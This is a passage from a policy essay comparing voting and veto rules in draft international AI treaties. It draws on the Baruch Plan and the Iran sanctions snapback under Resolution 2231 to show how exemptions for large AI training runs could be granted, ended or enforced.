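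A permanent exemption would need an amendment, which the United States could not pass alone. Its 52 per cent of the vote and the other founders' 15 per cent add up to 67 per cent, just over the required two-thirds. MacAskill's summary also requires six of the nine founders to agree, but his draft treaty omits this condition. Germany and the Netherlands would be founders, though the EU could join only as an ordinary member. If six founders had to agree, those two countries and any two other founders could block an amendment that removed a European exemption. Without that condition, the United States and the later investors could outvote all the other founders by 75 per cent to 15.

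The voting rules have a further gap. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent and the votes for those shares were removed from the total, the United States would hold 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, of the remaining votes, enough to take major decisions alone under the draft treaty's rule.

| Draft | Who can permit the run | Who can end the permit | Who can write a lasting exemption into the treaty |
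|---|---|---|---|
| International Superintelligence Agency | Ten of 15 council members | Probably eight of 15 | All parties, with no objections |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, if neither the US nor China objects | The technical body, if neither the US nor China objects | The US and China together |
| Intelsat for AGI | The US | The US | The US and enough others to reach two-thirds |

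A bloc without a veto would need a different strategy for each draft. Under the agency draft, it could campaign among the ten elected members. Under the other two, it would have to bargain with Washington, or with both Washington and Beijing. MacAskill suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment or bar American AI products from their markets. Such threats might win Europe a permit, but a poorer region with nothing comparable to withhold would have to rely on goodwill.

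### The Baruch Plan

Soon after the UN's founding, the United States tried to limit the veto directly. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. Once the controls were operating, the United States would give up its atomic bombs.

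Baruch based much of this on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state. But he added a demand that punishment for violations be certain, and insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not propose to abolish the veto on other subjects. Acheson thought the language on punishment would add nothing useful to the treaty and would probably lose it Soviet support.

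Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first and rejected any change to the veto. The Soviet government had reason to worry about majority voting, since most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. It also suspected that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, because the United States would keep its bombs while inspectors examined Soviet industry.

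At the end of 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In June 1948 nine of the Council's 11 members voted to approve the Commission's proposals, but the Soviet Union vetoed them. The Council could only send the reports on to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

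The plan might have failed even without the clause on punishment, because the two governments also disagreed about inspection, ownership and who should disarm first. Its failure still shows how hard it is to remove a veto through an institution that already has one. It is also doubtful that the clause would have worked in practice, because punishing a great power that had secretly built a bomb could have meant war under any voting rules.

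### How UN sanctions on Iran returned by default

In 2015 diplomats found a less direct way round the veto. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. If the Security Council had simply lifted the sanctions, reimposing them would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under Resolution 2231, a complaint that Iran had broken the deal would instead bring the sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

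Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back automatically, in a process that became known as snapback (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A single permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing the resolution but could not use its veto to prevent their return. All 15 Council members, including Russia and China, voted for this arrangement (UN Press, 2015, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*).

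Once a veto could no longer block snapback, governments argued about who could trigger it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that it still had the right to do so because Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most other Council members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

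France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They cited a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They had offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. China, Iran and Russia replied on 2 September that the notification was "null and void", partly because the Europeans had kept their own sanctions and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure.

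On 19 September the resolution to continue relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. It needed nine in favour, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The nine members that opposed relief would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution reimposing sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The reversed default therefore probably decided the legal outcome.

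The Europeans also faced a deadline. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, after which nobody could have triggered snapback and the sanctions relief would have become permanent. They had only weeks to use their power, which left little time for the inspection agreement that Iran and the IAEA announced on 10 September.

The UN Secretariat treats UN sanctions on Iran as having returned on 27 September 2025, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China say that snapback never took effect and that everything expired in October. They cannot veto existing sanctions, but they can obstruct the committee that oversees them, because it works by consensus.

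In March 2026, Russia and China objected to the Iran sanctions committee's draft report and held up the Security Council's monthly programme, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They could not veto the Council's discussion of the committee, because agenda votes are procedural, and members voted 11 to 2 to hold it. In April they apparently opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the expert panel. As of 10 September the committee still had no chair and no panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

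So snapback restored the legal obligation but not the system for supervising it. It also did not bring inspectors back. Britain told the Council in September 2026 that Iran had given the IAEA no access to nuclear sites since June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from February 2026, so it is hard to tell what the sanctions alone would have achieved.

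### Expiry dates, technical findings and reversed defaults

An expiry date is the simplest term to attach to an exemption in an AI treaty, because the exemption can end without anyone proving that the exempt bloc has done anything wrong. But it lets a veto holder end a harmless exemption by blocking its renewal, or demand an unrelated trade concession in return for renewing it. The treaty could reduce this danger by letting a large majority renew an exemption, with no member able to veto the renewal.

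The length of an exemption would also have to reflect how quickly a model can be trained. A one-year regional exemption would leave enough time for the 231-day run in the example, and the resulting model would still exist after the exemption ended. It would be safer to give each run its own permit and decide in advance who would hold the weights when the permit expired. A treaty that limited only how long a bloc may train models would leave their later use uncontrolled.

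An expiry date can weaken a treaty if it applies to a restriction instead of an exemption. In both MIRI-related drafts, the director-general can tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the agency draft, a simple majority could keep the tighter limit. In Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could let it lapse by withholding consent, for example to protect an ally's training run.

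A treaty could make an exemption depend on an independent technical finding instead of a date. Inspectors might have to certify that the training run had stayed within its permitted size and that the weights were secure. They could judge compute and physical security more consistently than whether a model was dangerous, which two Shanghai laboratories have already disagreed about.

Much depends on who appoints the inspectors and whether politicians can overrule them. In the agency draft, appointing or dismissing the director-general requires a two-thirds vote of the council. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would both have to agree on the appointment, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The inspectors' findings give little protection against an exemption if a great power that supports it can veto them.

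Under a snapback clause, an exemption could continue without regular votes until inspectors reported a breach, and would then lapse unless the council voted to keep it. Suppose inspectors report 80 per cent of unsafe exemptions and wrongly report 10 per cent of safe ones. Suppose also that five veto holders vote as in the first example, without regard to safety, so that a vote to keep an exemption passes 16.8 per cent of the time. An unsafe exemption would then survive about 33 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.168).

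| Default rule | Safe exemption survives | Unsafe exemption survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stands until the council revokes it | 83% | 83% |
| Lapses unless the council renews it | 17% | 17% |
| Lapses after a reported breach unless the council keeps it | 92% | 33% |

These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on how well inspectors detect unsafe exemptions. If inspectors caught only half of the unsafe exemptions, 58 per cent would survive. Even so, neither of the simpler rules can separate safe exemptions from unsafe ones when vetoes follow political interests.

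In the Iranian case, Resolution 2231 let any one participant start the process based on its own belief that a violation had occurred. An AI treaty could instead require a finding by inspectors or a complaint from several members, so that a rival could not threaten the bloc every month. It should also list the states that may complain and specify whether a state that leaves the treaty loses that right.

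The 30-day wait would be too long for AI unless training stopped at once. In 30 days, 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 260 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A bloc that expected to lose the vote would have a strong incentive to finish the run before the vote. If the inspectors turned out to be wrong, a temporary halt would do less damage, since the bloc could save the partly trained model and continue later.

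The treaty would also need a way to carry out the result without another vote. Inspectors already at the data centre could have standing authority to disconnect the chips. Scher and colleagues mention a more automatic method, in which new chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. They suggest it as a deterrent to leaving the treaty, but it could also enforce the end of an exemption. It would need secure hardware, and any licensing country could switch off another's chips during an unrelated dispute, so a bloc would be unwise to rely on them for essential services such as hospitals.

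### Would great powers join without a veto?

One objection is that great powers will not join a treaty that can overrule them, and the history of the UN supports it. In 1945 the great powers kept their veto when Australia and Belgium tried to weaken it for regional action, and in 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give it up even on atomic weapons. China did accept majority voting in the World AI Cooperation Organization, but that body has no power to limit anyone's AI training.

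Scher and colleagues take this objection seriously. They write that the Security Council's permanent members, and other countries with large economies and armed forces, will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Their two-member council gives the leading AI powers far more control than the 15-seat council in the September draft. It is probably more realistic, though much less fair to other countries.

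They also point out that a veto can protect a strict rule. Because both council members would have to agree to relax the limits, neither could relax them alone in response to short-term pressure. This works well if the treaty starts with a uniform limit and no exemptions. But if it starts with an exemption that stands until revoked, the same veto protects the exemption.

The objection is therefore much stronger against abolishing the veto than against changing the default. The United States and China could each keep a veto over new limits and amendments while agreeing that any regional exemption would lapse after a reported breach unless both voted to keep it. Neither could then preserve its own bloc's exemption alone, but each could end an exemption it believed the other was abusing. As rivals, they might value that power enough to accept the risk to their own exemptions.

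Resolution 2231 is only limited evidence that they would. Russia and China accepted a reversed default for ten years and for Iran's nuclear programme. No great power agreed that its own privileges would end unless its rivals renewed them. The United States might insist on a permanent exemption for its allies, and China might then demand one too. If both succeeded, each could veto the end of its own exemption, and the limit would mainly bind countries in neither bloc.
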